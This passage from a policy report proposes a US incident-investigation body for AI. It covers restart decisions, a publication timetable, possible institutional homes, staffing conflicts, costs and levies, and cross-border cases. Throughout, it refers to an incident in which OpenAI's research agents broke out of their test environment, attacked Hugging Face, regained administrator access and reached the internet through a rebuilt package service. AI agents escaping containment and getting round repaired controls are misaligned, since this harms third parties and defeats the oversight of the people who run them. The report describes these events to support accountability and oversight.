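Investigators should not normally have the much stronger power to order a lab to halt work, because a lab that feared a shutdown would have reason to contest every request for evidence. The one exception should be a hold of up to 72 hours on particular systems while investigators copy records that continued use might destroy.

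### Who decides when a lab may restart?

In transport, regulators usually make this decision. After the door plug blew out of the Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded similar planes the next day. Less than three weeks later, it cleared them to fly again after inspections. The NTSB did not finish its investigation until June 2025.

Separating the investigation from the decision to allow a restart lets each proceed at its own speed, because a regulator can judge whether a known danger is under control before anyone has fully explained it. It also protects the later findings, since investigators who had approved a restart would have to investigate their own decision if the agents escaped again.

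The main objection is that the investigators know most about the failure, and a second body would have to catch up. They can largely solve this by giving the regulator a written account of the facts and any remaining danger. A bigger difficulty is that no US regulator yet has a specific power to keep an AI lab's tests switched off, although the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would partly address this.

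OpenAI plans to define who inside the company may approve a restart. It also expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the tests on 27 June, when responders had already traced the alert to real activity by agents. But the company would still bear the cost of each pause, so its managers would still face pressure to end it.

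Before approving a restart, a regulator should ask independent testers to try to break out of the repaired environment. A brief check would not be enough. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through OpenAI's rebuilt package service failed, but about 35 hours later, agents reached the internet through it.

### A timetable

An AI investigator should publish its findings in stages, because a developer may release a new model before a full investigation ends. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about six weeks after it disclosed the attack. An accident board that took a year to report would still have had more than ten months to go.

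| When | What the investigator publishes |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days of a checkable claim | Whether the event happened |
| Within 30 days of opening a full investigation | The models involved, the sequence of events, known victims and missing records |
| As soon as it finds a continuing danger | Urgent recommendations, with public replies from labs due in 10 days |
| Every 90 days | The accounts still under test and its confidence in each |
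| Within nine months of opening a full investigation | The final report, with probable cause, contributing factors, comments and dissents |

A nine-month deadline would allow about six months for gathering and testing evidence, one for comments on the draft, and two for disputes over secrets. An investigator that needed longer would have to publish its reasons. Urgent advice need not wait for the final report, as the NTSB showed when it issued recommendations two months after the Merrimack Valley explosions.

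Early publication risks spreading mistakes. METR and Redwood's understanding of the agents' aims changed greatly on their third visit, so investigators should leave motive out of the preliminary facts. They should also openly correct any errors in the facts they publish.

If a full investigation had opened on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, the preliminary facts would have been due on 19 August, two weeks before Astra's release. They would have included the break-in of 19 July, when agents regained administrator access to the package service. The model behind those agents came from the same family as Astra, though OpenAI says it was a distinct model with different later training. The investigator could have urged OpenAI to test Astra under the same conditions, in a properly sealed environment, before releasing it. OpenAI could have refused, but it would have had to explain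 why publicly.

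## Who should run, staff and pay for the body?

Most of the published proposals on who should employ the investigators date from the months after the attack on Hugging Face, and they disagree about whether the United States needs a new agency.

### The proposals

Two years before the attack, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called for an independent investigation agency in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024). The paper compared how healthcare, transport and cybersecurity collect incident reports. Voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare, while transport had boards that looked for root causes. CSET wanted a similar board for significant AI incidents that would use compulsory, voluntary and public reports.

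Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed a stronger agency that could examine the model and the developer's records, then require every relevant developer to fix the problems it found. That would make the investigator a regulator too, although aviation, one of Ortega's examples, separates the two jobs. His scheme also covers only publicly released systems, so it would have excluded the research model behind most of the attack.

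In *The Guardian* on 8 September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, made the proposal closest to an accident board. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) quotes their article at length. They want a federal body modelled on the NTSB, with the power to compel documents and testimony, its own technical staff, and the freedom to bring in groups such as METR. To protect the labs, it would open cases only on clear triggers, keep some information confidential, have priority over other agencies, and keep each investigation "bound to the incident". Congress would have to word that last limit carefully, because a lab could use it to exclude the message boards from May, as OpenAI's agreement with METR did.

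Others would rely on Congress. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, wants immediate hearings and new reporting laws. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a temporary bipartisan commission, citing the 9/11 Commission. She would also put independent reviewers inside the labs immediately. Her commission would work out what government should do about AI, which is a different task from establishing what one lab's agents did.

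The best argument against an agency is that the president might control it. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that labs already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits more than a regulator controlled by the White House. That danger is real, but auditors who check a lab against a standard can't compel its managers to explain a decision. An investigator with no power to license or fine would also be less useful than a regulator to a president who wanted to reward or punish a company.

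### What happened to the Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government has already tried a board for digital incidents, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, after Russian hackers got into federal agencies through software made by SolarWinds. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022 with 15 part-time members. Some were officials from agencies such as the FBI, and others worked for companies, including Google, Verizon and Microsoft.

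The Cyber Safety Review Board had no subpoena power and did not control its own agenda. President Biden ordered it to start with the SolarWinds hack, but the Department of Homeland Security instead assigned it a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and the board never reviewed SolarWinds.

The board's most important report was about Microsoft. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. In September, Microsoft said the hackers had probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a failed system's memory. The board questioned this, and in November Microsoft told the board it had not found a crash dump containing the key. Microsoft corrected its public statement only in March 2024, after the board repeatedly asked about a correction.

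The board published its report in April 2024, less than eight months after announcing the review. It concluded that the breach was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul, though nobody could establish how the hackers had got the key. So a small board can test a company's account of a digital incident fairly quickly, even without physical evidence. But Microsoft had cooperated, and the board could have done little if the company had refused.

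On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the acting homeland security secretary dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was reviewing how Chinese hackers had got into American telephone networks. The secretary could dismiss its members by memo because no law required the board to exist. The Chemical Safety Board, which Congress created by law, has survived six White House requests to abolish it.

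### Five possible homes

| Home | Distance from regulators and labs | Legal powers | Technical skill | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New board | Far from both | Whatever Congress grants | Has to recruit everyone | Probably years |
| Branch of the NTSB | Far from both | Subpoenas and data demands, if Congress extends them to AI | Expert investigators, few AI specialists | Perhaps a year after a law passes |
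| Commerce Department's AI centre | Inside the likely regulator, and dependent on labs' goodwill | Cannot compel evidence | Experience of testing frontier models, but it has lost staff | Exists now |
| Licensed private verifiers | Commerce licenses them; labs choose them | A right to records, no subpoena | Potentially strong | Six months or more after a law passes |
| Nonprofits under public contract | Far from regulators, but dependent on labs' goodwill | None of their own | Strong, but few people | Weeks |

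The Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier models, recently renamed from CAISI to CAISSI, would be the obvious choice to run the body if it were in better condition. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has also stopped publishing its research. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

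The centre's staff now report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there and answer to the president's science and cybersecurity advisers. Some people think this could bring the centre more attention and money. The move would also make it much harder for the centre to publish something the White House disliked.

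Congress could fix some of this. In June a House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. But a LessWrong post, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the FRONTIER Act dropped its provisions for the centre. An earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the centre pay experts more than the normal federal scale. The bill as introduced does not mention the centre and instead gives the work to a new official, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint without Senate confirmation. It authorises no money for the official's office.

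Even if it were well funded, the centre would not belong in the Commerce Department. The same bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model, so after a disaster the centre's investigators might have to ask why the Secretary had not suspended the model involved.

Private verifiers have a similar problem with the labs that hire them. The bill's sponsors seem aware of it, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says Congress's auditors would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) suggests a better remedy, a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators so that labs no longer picked their own. The clearinghouse would make evaluators more independent but would not let them question an unwilling witness.

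Nonprofits could start soonest, and Congress already consults them. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Senator Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). A public contract could replace the free computing credits METR took from OpenAI, but it can't force a lab to open its files. Nonprofits would be most useful as experts working for a body with that power.

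That leaves a new board or a branch of the NTSB. A new board would work only on AI, but it could take a long time to set up. The CSB started work eight years after Congress created it. Bills for new boards can also stall early. A proposal for a weather disaster board reached the House in March 2026, and AIP's *National Weather Safety Board Act* (2026) lists two cosponsors and no action since.

The NTSB already has investigators, lawyers, a public docket and a reputation. But it has too few people for its current work, and its members' expertise is in transport. They would also have to divide their attention between AI cases and plane crashes.

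Congress could create a branch of the NTSB with its own budget and technical staff, then make it a separate board after about five years, much as it once separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation. This seems the quickest way to give investigators legal powers and independence from the labs, although Congress would still have to pass a law.

### Members whom the president can dismiss

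Congress used to protect members of independent agencies by letting the president dismiss them only for a good reason. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, which proposes a five-member regulator, Sunstein (2026) says the Supreme Court has recently rejected most such arrangements. He thinks Congress probably could not make an AI commission independent. He suggests that the president could publicly promise to respect its members' terms, but admits that nobody could enforce that promise.

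Requiring the president to give notice before removing an official is not much stronger. Federal law required a president to give 30 days' notice and reasons before removing an inspector general, the official who audits a department from within. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without notice. A judge later found this unlawful but did not reinstate them.

An AI investigator therefore needs protections that still work after the president dismisses board members. Congress should write labs' duty to preserve evidence into law, so that it applies no matter who sits on the board. It should also require career staff to publish the factual findings by a fixed date, even if the board has no quorum. The president could still replace the members who decide the probable cause, but readers could compare the board's conclusion with the published findings.

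Staggered terms and the NTSB's rules on party balance and succession would make it harder to change the body's direction suddenly. In February 2026, four NTSB board members, including the chair, told House leaders that an aviation safety bill would not implement many of the board's recommendations (NTSB, 2026). Criticising Congress in public takes some independence, although it is the president, not Congress, who can dismiss board members.

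### Staff who come from the labs

Most people who understand frontier models well enough to investigate them have worked for a lab, want to work for one, or have friends at one. Many also own shares. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, so an investigator with OpenAI shares would have to sell them or stay off an OpenAI case. Shares in Anthropic would be a problem too, because a damaging finding against OpenAI could raise their value. The simplest rule is that nobody on a case may own part of any frontier lab.

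The body's members should work for it full time and have no other employer, to avoid conflicts of interest. Heather Adkins, deputy chair of the Cyber Safety Review Board, had to stand aside from its review of Microsoft because she was a security executive at Google, a competitor.

Former lab employees should not work on cases about their old employer for two years, and should never work on a case about an event they worked on. People leaving the investigator are harder to control, because federal law stops them from representing a company before the government on a case they handled but doesn't stop them from taking a job there. They should have to wait a year before joining a lab they have investigated. A longer ban covering the whole industry would probably deter most good applicants, who would already be giving up a great deal of money because the normal federal pay scale stops at just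 under $200,000.

### What it would cost

The estimate below assumes six full investigations and 40 short first-stage inquiries a year. The prices are round guesses, and staff costs include benefits.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 40 people at $400,000 | $16.0 million |
| Other staff | 40 people at $220,000 | $8.8 million |
| Reading evidence with AI models | $2 million per full case, $50,000 per short inquiry | $14.0 million |
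| Rerunning incidents | 256 chips for 90 days per full case, at $4 per chip per hour | $13.3 million |
| Outside experts | $1 million per full case | $6.0 million |
| Offices, secure storage and travel | Fixed | $8.0 million |
| Total | | $66.1 million |

Computing makes up about 40% of the total budget. The allowance for reading evidence in a full case is five times the value of the credits METR received for its six-day inquiry. Halving the number of full cases would save about $16 million. One attempt to retrain a large model could use up the whole computing budget. The total is almost five times the CSB's budget, less than half the NTSB's, and below the roughly $80 million a year the British institute receives.

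Congress could fund the body from taxes through its annual budget. Labs would then have no control over the body's funding, but the White House and Congress would reconsider it every year, as they do with the US Chemical Safety Board's (CSB).

A levy on the labs should reach the AI investigator automatically under a formula in the law, because it would be steadier if nobody had to request it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote in Congress, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. But its director has to request each payment, and in February 2025 the acting director announced that he would not take the next one.

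Five labs that each met the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $10 billion over three years would together spend at least $16.7 billion a year, and a levy funding the investigator's whole budget would take 0.4% of that. The levy should depend on a lab's spending and never on its number of cases, because a fee per case would punish labs for reporting incidents and give the investigator a reason to open more cases. Labs would still complain that they were paying for their own critics, and some of the public would suspect them of buying influence, but neither worry is very strong if no lab can set, delay or withhold the payment.

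### Duplication, quiet years and borders

A new body would add to a long list of agencies that can already question a lab. The National Law Review notes that the Justice Department can use fraud, antitrust and national security laws, and that an executive order in June directed it to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Arnold and Llerena propose giving one safety investigator priority. This would help with federal agencies, but state attorneys general would keep their powers unless Congress took them away. They might ask labs for less if they could rely on a certified factual report.

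It seems unlikely that the investigators will soon have so little work that they lose their skills. Labs disclosed attacks in 2026, and according to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. If labs become much better at containing their agents, the staff could study near misses, check whether labs had carried out earlier recommendations, and rehearse with invented cases. If the body were a branch of the NTSB, it could also lend staff to investigations of automated vehicles.

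The hardest of these problems is that incidents cross borders. The agents in OpenAI's case used a German wiki, a British institute tested American models on the live internet, and the disputed claim about Kimi K3 concerns a Chinese lab. Countries also disagree on what counts as a serious incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act's definition was written for AI systems and never adapted for the models they are built on. Of the four kinds of harm in the definition, only serious harm to property or the environment could plausibly cover the Hugging Face attack.

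Aviation has a workable rule for accidents that involve several countries. The country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed or built the plane may each send a representative. An AI attack may happen in several countries at once, so the country where the lab keeps its records should lead instead, and the victims' countries should be able to send representatives with access to the evidence.

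The rule depends on governments being willing to cooperate. An American or British investigator could not make Moonshot hand over its transcripts. It could still examine the test environment AISI built and any records from victims, and publish what it could establish without the lab's help.
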